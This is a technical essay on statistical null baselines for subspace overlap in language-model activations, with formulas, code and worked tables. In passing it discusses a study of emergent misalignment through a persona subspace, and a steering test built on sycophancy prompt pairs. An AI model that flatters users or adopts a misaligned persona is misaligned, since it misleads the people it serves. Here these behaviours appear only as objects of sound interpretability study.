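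It would be more informative to split the correct answers at random into two halves and measure the overlap between their subspaces. If it were just as high as the overlap between correct and incorrect answers, correctness would make no visible difference to these directions. That would support Jha and colleagues' main claim that these coordinates keep the text coherent and barely distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning.

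Elsayed and colleagues used principal components, but they found less overlap than expected between random subspaces, so this choice doesn't weaken their result. If preparation and movement had shared one covariance, their principal components would have overlapped much more than random subspaces do.

### The case for the uniform comparison

The directions that a covariance-matched comparison discounts may be the ones that most affect the model's predictions, even if every concept shares them. Jha and colleagues removed their high-average coordinates from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, then restored each activation to its original length. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 10 to about 2 million. Removing the same number of other coordinates raised it only to 35.

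Some evidence also suggests that dominant directions help the model learn. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) estimated low-rank subspaces from activations during training and compared them with the gradients, which are used to update the model. The gradients were unusually strong in these subspaces compared with control subspaces of the same rank. The paper also notes that concentrating activity in a few directions may implicitly reduce dimension and so help large models generalise. If so, two concepts that both rely on these directions may be related in a way that matters for training, but a covariance-matched comparison would include the resulting overlap in the chance level.

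A stricter comparison can account for most of an overlap. Picozzi subtracted the part that all models shared from each model's output geometry, then compared the leading directions of the remainder across model families. Random displacements of matching size reproduced all but about 9% of the raw overlap. The reproduced part isn't necessarily an artefact, but it can't be evidence for anything more specific than the sizes of the displacements.

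For some purposes, the reason for an overlap doesn't matter. Suppose a researcher deletes a rank-16 concept subspace from the activations and wants to know how much of another rank-16 subspace is removed too. The normalised overlap gives the average share removed, whether the overlap comes from a common mechanism or from a few high-variance directions. The uniform comparison then shows whether this edit removes more of the second subspace than deleting a random subspace of the same rank would.

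Another option is to keep the uniform baseline and whiten the activations, which means rescaling the space so that all directions have equal variance. This turns covariance-matched subspaces into uniformly random ones, but it also changes the principal angles between the real subspaces. Picozzi points out that a model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set of coordinates, because later layers can undo any invertible linear change. Raw angles are relevant for edits to the original activations, while whitened angles are better for testing whether two concepts are related beyond their shared variance.

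The random subspaces in Park and colleagues' baselines were nearly perpendicular. But when they projected real activations onto random directions and compared the result with the activations in their probe's subspace, linear CKA was as high as 0.2. Activations along nearly perpendicular directions can be correlated if both directions contain a little of the same dominant component. For two uniformly random directions, the expected squared correlation is again about one divided by the effective dimension.

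A covariance-matched comparison can also hide a real relationship if the activations come only from prompts about the two concepts. The concepts may then account for much of the variance, so the random subspaces tend to align with the concept directions. Adding ordinary text to the covariance estimate reduces this problem, but the chance level then depends on how much we add.

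## How should a permuted-label comparison be built?

In a permuted-label comparison, we generate random subspaces by keeping the activations fixed, shuffling the concept labels and refitting with the same estimator we used on the real labels. The random subspaces therefore reflect the estimator's tendency to favor certain directions. Covariance-matched subspaces only approximate this tendency, and they do so poorly for principal components.

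### Refitting on shuffled labels

Suppose n prompts each have an activation and a concept label. The procedure is as follows.

1. Fit the two subspaces with the real labels and compute their overlap.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts and leave the activations alone.
3. Rerun the whole estimator, including every choice that depended on the labels, such as the penalty on large weights, the layer and the rank.
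4. Compute the overlap with the same formula.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, perhaps a thousand times.

For one concept at two layers, with subspaces spanned by class means, the code is short:

```
def subspace(X, Y):          # Y has one 0/1 column per class
    M = (Y / Y.sum(axis=0)).T @ (X - X.mean(axis=0))
    return np.linalg.svd(M.T, full_matrices=False)[0][:, :Y.shape[1]-1]
null = []
for _ in range(1000):
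    s = np.random.permutation(len(Y))
    A, B = subspace(X1, Y[s]), subspace(X2, Y[s])
    null.append(np.sum((A.T @ B)**2) / A.shape[1])
```

Researchers are most likely to leave the choice of rank out of the rerun. Suppose the rule is to keep enough directions to explain 90% of the variance among the class means. Weekday means that lie close to a plane would give rank 2. Means computed from shuffled labels lack that structure and might need four or five directions, which raises their chance overlap. Rerunning the rule tests the procedure as the researcher used it. Fixing the rank at 2 doesn't give an exactly valid test, because the real labels determined that number, but it shows whether the orientation of the subspaces matters apart from their size. I would report both comparisons.

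Some rules can also return no subspace. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, used a permutation test to decide how many probe directions to keep, and dropped 20 combinations of model, task, layer and concept because the test kept none. Shuffled labels would often give the same result. A subspace of rank zero has a total overlap of zero, but its normalised overlap is undefined, so we have to decide how to score it before running the comparison.

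Refitting a thousand times can be fast if the probe is fit by least squares. Such a probe is linear in its labels, and the matrix that turns labels into predictions depends only on the activations. Once that matrix is computed, each shuffle takes a single matrix-vector product. *Excess Separability* (2026) applies this method to probes for detecting whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, and estimates that 1,000 shuffles at each of 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. The same method works for the probe's weights, but not for logistic regression, which needs a new fit for every shuffle.

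### Why shuffled class means follow the variance of the activations

Take two classes with m and n − m prompts, and let S be the sample covariance matrix of all n activations, ignoring the labels. Shuffling the labels amounts to drawing m of the n activations without replacement. Over all shuffles, the difference between the two class means averages zero, and its covariance is exactly

$$\Big(\frac1m+\frac1{n-m}\Big)S.$$

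This holds for any set of activations, Gaussian or not. The class sizes affect only the factor in front, so they change the length of the difference but have little effect on its direction.

With K classes of equal size, the shuffled means span K − 1 dimensions. We can choose K − 1 uncorrelated contrasts between them, each with covariance proportional to S. If every class has dozens of prompts, the contrasts are also close to Gaussian, so the permuted-label subspace is nearly a covariance-matched random subspace. For five classes and the 1/i spectrum from the previous section, the chance overlap is therefore again about 0.055.

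The matrix S also contains the variance that the concept itself causes. For two equal classes whose means differ by δ, it is approximately

$$S\approx W+\tfrac14\,\delta\delta^\top,$$

where W is the covariance within the classes. The stronger the concept, the more its own direction stands out in S, and the more the shuffled directions lean towards it.

The comparison may also be biased in the other direction. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) found that concept directions in activation space lie mostly among the low-variance components, and more so in later layers. Shuffled class means tend to lie along the high-variance components. If both hold for the concepts under study, shuffled subspaces would overlap in directions that are mostly absent from the real ones, and two related concepts could overlap less than two shuffled ones. This is an inference from the paper's variance measurements, but it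 is a reason not to treat a low result as proof that two concepts are unrelated.

### What to shuffle for each question

The right shuffle depends on the question.

| Question | What to shuffle | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Does a concept keep its directions from one layer to another? | The labels, in the same order at both layers | The activations at both layers and the link between them for each prompt |
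| Do two concepts share directions at one layer? | Both sets of labels as a unit, so that each prompt receives another prompt's pair of labels | The activations and how often the two concepts occur together |
| Does a concept use the same directions in two contexts? | The labels within each context, separately | The activations and class sizes in each context |

The null distribution should contain every source of overlap except the one we are testing for. When we shuffle labels, they generally keep their relation only to what we shuffle with them.

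When we compare two layers, unwanted overlap comes mainly from the model copying activations forward. A transformer layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so much of the activation at one layer is still there at the next. The same prompts also pass through both layers. If we use the same shuffle at both layers and it happens to put more long prompts in one class, the difference in length affects both sets of class means.

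To see how much this matters, let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the covariance matrices at the two layers and $S_{12}$ the matrix of covariances between them. For two classes and a single shared permutation, the typical cosine between the shuffled directions is about

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}S_{12}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}S_1\,\operatorname{tr}S_2}}.$$

The numerator sums each neuron's covariance with itself across the two layers. If the later activation is the earlier one plus new material that is uncorrelated with it and equally variable, then $\operatorname{tr}S_{12}=\operatorname{tr}S_1$ and $\operatorname{tr}S_2=2\operatorname{tr}S_1$, so the cosine is about 0.71 and the squared cosine about 0.5. If the labels are permuted independently at each layer, the inner product averages zero, and only the shared shape of the two covariance matrices contributes to the squared cosine. For an effective dimension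 of 48, the squared cosine is about 0.02. A real concept with a squared cosine of 0.4 would therefore look remarkable against independent permutations, even though an arbitrary labelling of the same prompts would persist across the layers just as well.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a result that this comparison would help interpret. In four models, steering directions (vectors added to activations to change behaviour) had a cosine of about 0.5 with their own versions two layers away. At eight layers, the cosine was almost as low as for random directions. One direction, built from risk-taking personas, still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 after 14 to 16 layers. A shared permutation would show whether this direction is unusually stable or whether any division of the same prompts would give a similar result.

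The error from independent permutations can be large. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) looked for the first layer at which a protein-folding network encodes where other molecules bind. One rule required a probe to beat its chance threshold at three consecutive layers. If the 48 layers were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, this would happen by chance in at most 46 × 0.05³, or 0.6%, of cases. When each permutation was applied to every layer, it happened in 12% to 17% of cases, because neighbouring layers tend to exceed their thresholds together.

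Gröger and colleagues also apply one permutation to every layer of a model, as do You and colleagues, because both report the highest similarity over all pairs of layers. Independent permutations would err the other way here, pushing the chance level up by giving many separate chances of a high score. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses both shared and independent permutations. It shuffles each model's performance and confidence together, which keeps the relation between them, but uses a separate permutation for each of the two models it compares.

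### Two concepts on the same prompts

If two concepts tend to occur together, shuffling their labels across prompts while keeping each pair together still gives overlapping directions. The cosine between the two shuffled directions averages roughly the correlation between the labels. For example, if "formal" and "polite" each apply to half of the prompts and the two labels agree on 80% of them, the correlation is 0.6, so the cosine averages roughly 0.6.

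Shuffling pairs leaves a worse problem, which arises when only one of the concepts affects the activations. Suppose politeness changes them and formality does not. The formal prompts are still more often polite, so the difference between the formal and informal averages is 0.6 times the politeness difference, plus noise. With enough prompts, the politeness and formality directions have a cosine close to 1. The shuffled pairs would give a cosine of about 0.6, so we would wrongly conclude that the model relates the two concepts.

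We can include this effect in the null distribution by shuffling the formality labels only among prompts with the same politeness label, and keeping the real politeness subspace. The shuffled formality direction then still includes 0.6 times the politeness difference. If we can choose the prompts, it is better to use every combination of the two labels equally often.

### When shuffled labels answer the wrong question

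Shuffling the labels removes the concept altogether, so a permuted-label comparison represents a case where the labels mean nothing in either context. Researchers often want to test a narrower possibility, which this comparison doesn't represent, that the model encodes the concept strongly in both contexts but along unrelated directions.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses separate null distributions for these questions. It shuffles the labels to test whether a label can be decoded, and it reorders the neurons separately within each condition to test whether the decoding carries over between conditions. The reordering preserves the distances between activations within a condition but breaks the alignment between conditions. It also moves the neurons with unusually large activations to different positions in each condition, so the null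 distribution, like the uniform comparison, leaves out the overlap those neurons cause.

Another option is to compare one set of real subspaces with another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured how much subspaces for a persona overlap across four subject areas, and did the same for style and topic. It then pooled the subspaces of two types and reassigned the type labels at random. The persona subspaces had a normalised overlap of 0.513, over 600 times the uniform chance level, but the style subspaces reached 0.801. Shuffling individual prompts could not have shown that the style subspaces overlap more, because it would have replaced them with noise.

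Some label shuffles leave the subspace unchanged, so they can't be used to test its overlap with another. *Context Is King* (2026) tests whether a model arranges days or months in a given order by shuffling which label belongs to which class mean. That works for its question, but the class means still span the same subspace, so every shuffled overlap would equal the real one. Swapping the members of some prompt pairs has the same problem if the subspace comes from uncentred principal components of the differences within pairs. A swap only reverses the sign of a difference, and these components don't depend on the signs.

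### Exchangeability

A permutation test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that if the relationship we are testing for were absent, every reordering the test allows would be as probable as the real order. The real overlap would then be another draw from the null distribution.

Repeated measurements often violate this assumption. Suppose 1,000 tokens come from 50 documents, 20 from each, and every document is either formal or informal. All 20 tokens of a document share its label, so shuffling individual token labels produces labellings that could never have occurred and gives the wrong chance level. The real class difference is a difference between document averages, which lie in a space of at most 49 dimensions after we subtract their mean. Two unrelated labellings of the documents therefore have an expected squared cosine of at least about 1/49, or 0.02. With shuffled token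 labels, the difference can lie in a space of up to 999 dimensions, which could lower the chance level to 0.001. In this case we should shuffle the labels of whole documents.

If the label varies within each group, we should usually shuffle within the groups. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues shuffled binding-site labels within each protein, so every protein kept its number of sites. Shuffling across proteins would have made the null task easier than the real one. Shuffling within groups also controls for a nuisance variable, such as word length. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compared how image models represent written words, and shuffled words only among others of the same length, so similarity due to length stayed in the null distribution.

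A permuted comparison is not necessarily strict, because shuffling can remove other structure that contributes to the overlap. Picozzi reports an overlap of 0.698 between the leading directions of two model families, compared with 0.025 after shuffling the words. But the shuffle also removed the families' agreement on which words move far from their usual position. The random displacements of matching size from the previous section preserve that agreement, and they gave an overlap of 0.636.

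When prompts come in pairs, we should swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs, which reverses the sign of those pairs' differences. If each pair contains the same question with a truthful and an untruthful answer, the topic cancels out of the difference. Shuffling labels freely among all the prompts would bring the topic back.

### SteerCheck and the target that remains

Swapping within pairs is the strongest of three comparisons that Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) present in *STEERCHECK*, a test of whether a steering direction has a specific effect. They took 128 pairs of prompts about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and averaged the differences between the members of each pair at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They then normalised this average to get the steering direction.

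They then drew 320 random directions from each of three null distributions. Isotropic directions are uniformly random. PCA directions are random within the span of the top eight principal components of the activations. For each sign-randomised direction, they reversed each pair's difference with probability one half and averaged again. To make the effects comparable, they scaled every direction until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount. The real direction had a mean effect of 4.23 on the model's preference between two answers.

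| Null distribution | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above the real effect | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The isotropic value matches theory, since Qwen3-14B has a width of 5,120 and 1/√5,120 is 0.014. If the real direction lay entirely within the eight PCA components, the PCA standard deviation would be 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured 0.338 implies that about 91% of the direction's squared length lies there. Unlike the directions in *Concepts Whisper*, this one is mostly made of high-variance components.

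The real direction passed the preregistered test on the mean effect against isotropic and PCA directions but failed against sign-randomised ones. The sign-randomised directions were hard to beat because randomising the signs had largely reproduced the real direction, which it was supposed to remove. The effect of these directions rose with their cosine with the real direction (rank correlation 0.94), and all four draws that beat the real direction had cosines above 0.8 with it.

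### Why more pairs do not help

It is surprising at first that 128 random signs don't cancel the concept. Let $d_i$ be the difference within pair i and u the unit vector along the average difference. The sign-randomised vector is

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i d_i,$$

where each $\varepsilon_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its component along u is the average of $\varepsilon_i\,(d_i^\top u)$. The signs are independent, so this component has mean zero and variance

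$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_i(d_i^\top u)^2=\frac{\operatorname{rms}(d_i^\top u)^2}{n},$$

where rms stands for the root mean square over pairs. The same calculation gives the average squared length of v. The cross terms vanish, and

$$E\|v\|^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\|d_i\|^2=\frac{\operatorname{rms}(\|d_i\|)^2}{n}.$$

The cosine is the component divided by the length. If the length doesn't vary much, the standard deviation of the cosine is about

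$$A=\frac{\operatorname{rms}(d_i^\top u)}{\operatorname{rms}(\|d_i\|)}.$$

The two factors of √n cancel because adding pairs shrinks the component along u and all the other components at the same rate, and the cosine depends only on their ratio. The square of A is the share of the pairs' total squared length that lies along the average direction. If all pairs have the same difference, A is 1 and every sign-randomised direction is u or −u for any number of pairs, unless the signs cancel completely.

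For the sycophancy pairs, A is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. The gap is partly because v tends to be longer when its component along u is large, which lowers the largest cosines. Luo and colleagues also simulated 4,000 draws for each of 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted this standard deviation with a correlation of 0.98 and an average error of 0.075. They warn that the approximation gets worse when some pairs have much larger differences than others. All 21 combinations came from two related series of Qwen models, so it is unclear how common such high values are in other models.

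### What the remaining alignment does to the test

Luo and colleagues emphasise that the test remains valid despite this alignment. Its validity depends on whether the two members of each pair are exchangeable. If they are, the real direction is one more random-sign draw, and the test raises false alarms at the stated rate. When there is a real effect, the alignment limits what the test can distinguish, because many of the random directions then contain much of that effect. A pass is still evidence against arbitrary signs, but a failure doesn't show that the direction is unspecific. They therefore recommend reporting A and the distribution of the cosines with every such comparison.

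Exchangeability is the weaker assumption for this dataset because the preferred answer in every pair begins with "No" and the other with "Yes". A direction that separates the two words would look systematic even if it had nothing to do with sycophancy. Luo and colleagues note that the dataset can't be used to check for this, and that the test is therefore not an unconditional test of meaning.

Ordinary shuffles of class labels also leave part of the real difference in place. With 100 prompts per class, a typical shuffle leaves about 7% of it, because it rarely moves exactly half of each class. This remainder matters because averaging over 100 prompts reduces the noise by a similar factor. In *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations*, Yang, Hannig and colleagues (2021) simulated two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions and examined the shuffle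 with the largest difference between class means. The angle between that difference and the real one was 56° when the classes were moderately separated and 8° when they were ten times further apart. Beyond a certain point, increasing the separation lowered their measure of evidence.

### Balanced shuffles

Yang and colleagues propose using only balanced shuffles, where each new class takes half of its members from each old class. The real difference then cancels out of the null directions on average. Luo and colleagues later did something similar for pairs, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16. Their direction for switching from English to French passed all three comparisons in both models they tested, so the full test can be passed. But none of the passes held up when they allowed for a small departure from exchangeability.

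Balanced shuffles lose the usual guarantee on the false-alarm rate. They leave out the labellings most similar to the real one, which are the most likely to give similar values, so an ordinary result can look extreme. Balanced permutations do not form a group, because performing two in a row can give an unbalanced one. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) warns that tests based on such a set can raise far too many or too few false alarms. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) argues that the permutations need not form a group as long as they divide all possible labellings into separate sets, but balanced shuffles fail this condition too.

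Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Monte Carlo testing*, prove that for two classes of equal size, balanced shuffles raise the false alarm rate by at most a factor of about two, plus a term that they expect to shrink like 1/n. At a threshold of 0.05, the true rate in a large sample is therefore at most a little over 0.1, but very small p-values remain unreliable.

Shuffling within documents, within pairs or among words of equal length doesn't have this problem, because repeating such a shuffle never moves a label out of its group. A rule such as "swap only prompts of similar length" can fail, because two permitted swaps in a row can move a label further than the rule allows. Barber and Ramdas construct an example with n observations where such a rule gives a p-value of 1/n about 18% of the time although there is no effect. They instead apply two random shuffles in a row, each moving labels at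 most half the permitted distance, which again limits the inflation to a factor of two.

### From directions to subspaces

Luo and colleagues measured the leak for single directions, and we infer its size for concept subspaces from the same argument. We would replace $d_i^\top u$ with the length of $d_i$ after projecting it onto the real concept subspace, and A² with the share of the total squared length inside that subspace. That share should roughly predict the normalised overlap between a shuffled subspace and the real one. This prediction will tend to be too high when a few directions dominate, because a subspace can contain each direction only once.

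The leak has a smaller effect on overlap tests than it did on the steering test, because an overlap test compares two shuffled subspaces with each other, while the steering test compared each shuffled direction with the real one. Let h be the average normalised overlap between a shuffled subspace and the real one. If we draw two shuffled subspaces of the same rank independently from the same distribution, their average overlap is at least h². (This follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the average projector.) For the sycophancy directions, h is about 0.577², or 0.33, so the leak alone would raise the chance level to at least 0.11. That is far above the uniform level of 0.0002 but well below 1.

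Using the same permutation at two layers can leak more of the real concept into the null distribution. Any imbalance in the shuffled classes is the same at both layers, so both subspaces lean towards the real concept in the same draws. Saving each shuffled subspace's overlap with the real one helps to check for this. If the highest null overlaps come from the shuffles closest to the real concept, the comparison is probably too strict to reveal a moderate relationship.

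## How is an observed overlap tested and reported?

The most general test counts how many null draws overlap at least as much as the real subspaces do. Suppose we draw B pairs of subspaces from the null distribution, whether uniformly random, covariance-matched or refitted on shuffled labels, and b of the pairs reach the observed overlap. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

### Counting null draws

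The formula counts the observed overlap as one more draw. If the relationship is absent, the observed value is exchangeable with the B null values, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values. The chance that p is 0.05 or less is then at most 5%, for any number of draws and any shape of the null distribution. The fraction b/B lacks this guarantee and gives a p-value of zero whenever no draw reaches the observed overlap.

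With B random draws, the smallest attainable p-value is 1/(1 + B). In *LAYERSCOPE*, Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compared how models represent videos and their text descriptions. In each of 32 comparisons across models, tasks and depths, they reassigned the texts to the videos 1,000 times. At the final depth, the true pairing beat all 1,000 reassignments on every measure that depends on the pairing, so each of those p-values is 1/1,001. These p-values show that the pairing matters, but not whether it matters more in one model than in another.

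More comparisons require more draws. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons m, so at a threshold of 0.05 a result can pass only if the number of draws B is at least 20m − 1. That is 19 draws for one comparison, 639 for 32 and 4,079 for 204.

Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of models with 500 permutations each, so none of their p-values could fall below 0.002, and no pair could have passed a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025. They instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values and counts the k smallest as significant if the kth is at most 0.05k/204. Nine pairs with the minimum p-value would all pass, but one related pair among 203 unrelated ones would almost certainly fail. All 204 pairs passed, most with p-values at or near the minimum.

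The number of draws also limits the precision of the estimated p-value. If the true p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of 0.015 with 200 draws and 0.007 with 1,000. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 draws because their 5% thresholds had stabilized at that number. Two hundred draws are reasonable for a single comparison, but too few for a result close to the threshold.

### When the formula is enough

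For uniformly random subspaces whose ranks we fixed in advance, the formulas for the mean and variance are often enough to test an overlap without simulation. In our example, two rank-64 subspaces had an overlap of 0.02, which is 13 standard deviations above chance. Simulating a thousand random overlaps would only give p = 0.001.

Closer to the mean, the p-value depends on the shape of the distribution. When the ranks are small relative to d, the entries of $U^\top V$ are nearly independent Gaussians, so d times the total overlap approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with pq degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of pq squared independent standard Gaussians). This distribution has a long upper tail when pq is small. The table shows how many standard deviations above the mean an overlap must be to reach a given p-value.

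| Rank of both subspaces | p = 0.05 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Normal distribution | 1.6 | 3.1 |

An excess of five standard deviations has a probability of about 3 in 10 million under a normal distribution, but about 1 in 1,000 for two random planes. At low ranks, we should therefore use chi-squared percentiles or simulate.

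Simulation is also necessary if the null subspaces follow the covariance of the activations, or if we chose the ranks using the data or searched for the highest overlap. Gröger and colleagues note that a formula derived for one way of centring or rescaling the data can fail for another, which is a practical reason to prefer permutations.

### A score that is zero at chance

A p-value measures evidence, not the size of an overlap. To measure size, Gröger and colleagues define a calibrated score. They pool the observed score with the null scores, sort them, and take the 95th percentile τ as the threshold. With 999 null draws, this is the 950th of the 1,000 values in ascending order. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

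$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big).$$

This score is the chance-corrected overlap with the 95th percentile in place of the chance average and negative values set to zero. A positive score therefore implies a p-value of at most 0.05, and a perfect overlap still scores 1.

The two corrections can disagree at low ranks. For the rank-64 subspaces, the 95th percentile is 0.0162, so an overlap of 0.02 has a calibrated score of 0.0039 and a chance-corrected overlap of 0.0044. If one of the two subspaces is a single direction, the chance-corrected overlap is still 0.0044, but the 95th percentile rises to 0.0204, so the calibrated score is zero.

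The calibrated score also depends on the chosen percentile and on the scale of the measure. Taking the square root of every overlap leaves the p-value unchanged, because the order stays the same, but raises the calibrated score for the rank-64 pair from 0.0039 to 0.016. The score also can't distinguish an ordinary overlap from an unusually low one, because every overlap below the threshold gets a score of zero.

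### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Suppose we estimate a subspace for each of two concepts at every layer of a 32-layer model, then report the highest overlap among the 32 × 32 = 1,024 layer pairs. Even if the concepts are unrelated, this maximum will be well above the average overlap.

Suppose every subspace has rank 64 in 4,096 dimensions, and the highest overlap among 1,024 layer pairs is 0.0165. For a layer pair chosen in advance, this overlap would be 2.6 standard deviations above the chance mean, with a p-value of about 0.006. But if all 64 subspaces were independent and uniformly random, we would expect about six of the 1,024 pairs to reach 0.0165.

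Real layers aren't independent. The middle row of the table is for an extreme case where the layers form four blocks of eight and each concept's subspace is identical throughout a block. That leaves only 4 × 4 = 16 distinct comparisons.

| Comparison | Average highest overlap by chance | 95th percentile | p-value of 0.0165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 0.0156 | 0.0162 | 0.006 |
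| Best of 1,024, four blocks of identical layers | 0.0162 | 0.0166 | 0.09 |
| Best of 1,024, independent layers | 0.0168 | 0.0170 | 0.997 |

We rarely know how strongly the layers depend on each other, but we don't need to. Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search in each null draw. They apply one permutation to all layers, recompute every layer pair and keep the maximum. The observed maximum is then compared with these null maxima. When the reported summary is a maximum, this is the maxT procedure that Westfall and Young described in 1993. For two concepts in one model, with the `subspace` function from the section on permuted labels, the code is:

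```
def best(Ya, Yb):          # layers: one activation matrix per layer
    A = [subspace(X, Ya) for X in layers]
    B = [subspace(X, Yb) for X in layers]
    return max(np.sum((a.T @ b)**2) / min(a.shape[1], b.shape[1])
               for a in A for b in B)
observed, null = best(Ya, Yb), []
for _ in range(999):
    s = np.random.permutation(len(Ya))
    null.append(best(Ya[s], Yb[s]))
p_value = (1 + sum(t >= observed for t in null)) / 1000
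```

This is a single test, so 999 draws are plenty. A Bonferroni correction over the 1,024 pairs would need at least 20,479 draws, and it would be too strict for layers that resemble each other.

Taking the maximum over layer pairs inflates the score even if each pair is calibrated separately. About 5% of unrelated pairs, or 51 out of 1,024, would still have a positive calibrated score, and the maximum would be the highest of these. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models of 2 to 128 unrelated layers, the highest score rose with depth both for raw CKA and after separate calibration, but not when they calibrated the maximum itself.

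Searching many pairs for the highest overlap inflates the result more at low ranks, where individual overlaps vary more relative to their mean. At rank 64, the highest overlap among 1,024 independent pairs is only about 7% above the chance mean. For single directions, the median of the highest squared cosine among 1,024 pairs is almost 12 times the chance mean.

If the rank differs between layers, the layers with the highest ranks have the highest chance overlap, so the maximum will tend to come from them whether or not they are related. We can avoid this by subtracting each layer pair's null mean from its overlap and dividing by its null standard deviation before taking the maximum, both in the real data and in every null draw.

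### Four scales for the same result

The same result can look very different when reported as a ratio to chance, a number of standard deviations above chance, a chance-corrected overlap or a p-value. In the next table, two rank-16 subspaces always have a normalised overlap of 0.05, and only the width of the model changes. This overlap is compared with the overlaps of 999 pairs of uniformly random subspaces.

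| Width d | Chance overlap | Ratio to chance | Standard deviations above chance | Chance-corrected overlap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.0208 | 2.4 | 16 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| 4,096 | 0.0039 | 12.8 | 134 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| 16,384 | 0.0010 | 51.2 | 569 | 0.049 | 0.001 |

The ratio is the overlap times d/k, so it grows in proportion to the width d when the overlap and the rank k are fixed. The subspaces in the last row overlap no more than those in the first. A wide model can therefore produce a large ratio from a small overlap. The persona subspaces in the previous section had an overlap of 0.513, more than 600 times the uniform chance level, but identical subspaces would only have about doubled that ratio.

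The number of standard deviations grows with width too. If the ranks are small relative to d and the ratio to chance is r, it is approximately

$$z\approx(r-1)\sqrt{\frac{pq}{2}}.$$

An overlap of three times chance is only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean for two single directions, but about 90 for two subspaces of rank 64. The strength of the evidence is therefore hard to judge from the ratio without the ranks.

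Gröger and colleagues compared several of these scales on unrelated simulated data. Subtracting the null mean, correcting for chance and using their calibrated score all gave an appropriate baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation caused artefacts when the null distribution was skewed, as it is for CKA when chance values are near the maximum of 1.

Of the four, the chance-corrected overlap is best for comparing the size of overlaps across models and ranks, and the p-value is best for judging whether chance could explain the result.

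### Testing for orthogonality

Random subspaces of low rank are already almost perpendicular, so a claim that a model keeps two concepts in orthogonal subspaces requires an overlap that is unusually low even for random subspaces. We therefore test the lower tail, and b now counts the null draws whose overlap is at most the observed one.

How far below chance can an overlap be? The mean total overlap is pq/d. When the ranks are small relative to d, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of about √(2pq)/d. Zero therefore lies

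$$\frac{pq/d}{\sqrt{2pq}/d}=\sqrt{\frac{pq}{2}}$$

standard deviations below the mean. The width cancels out, so a wider model doesn't make deliberate orthogonality any easier to detect. This is also the formula for z with r = 0, apart from the sign.

An overlap of zero is 0.7 standard deviations below the mean for two single directions and 1.4 below it for two planes. The null distribution isn't normal at these ranks, so an overlap of exactly zero would still be very unlikely by chance. But estimated subspaces are never exact. Suppose the true subspaces are perpendicular, and a share η of each estimated direction's squared length is random noise. The expected overlap is then about 1 − (1 − η)² times the chance level. The last column of the table gives the largest η at which this expected overlap still reaches p = 0.05.

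| Rank of both subspaces | Standard deviations from zero to the mean | Overlap needed for p = 0.05, relative to chance | Largest share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.18 | 9% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.50 | 29% |
| 16 | 11.3 | 0.86 | 62% |

We can't distinguish deliberate orthogonality from chance with a single pair of subspaces of rank 1 or 2, but we can with several pairs. If we add up the total overlaps of m independent pairs, a sum of zero is √(mpq/2) standard deviations below the mean. For ten pairs of planes, that is 4.5 standard deviations, and the average overlap only has to be below about two-thirds of the chance level to be distinguishable from chance.

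### Five factors in a small transformer

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token combined one symbol from every process, but the model received it only as a single number from 0 to 431. To predict the next token, the model could track each process separately, which takes ten dimensions (two per process), or track all combinations of their states, which takes 242. Shai and colleagues predicted that it would track the processes separately and represent them in orthogonal subspaces.

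To find the subspace for each of the five processes, Shai and colleagues varied that process's symbols while keeping the other four fixed, subtracted the mean activation for each fixed setting, and took the top two principal components. They measured the normalised overlap of each of the ten pairs of planes during training and compared it with the range in randomly initialised models. The planes overlapped substantially at first, and all ten overlaps fell markedly.

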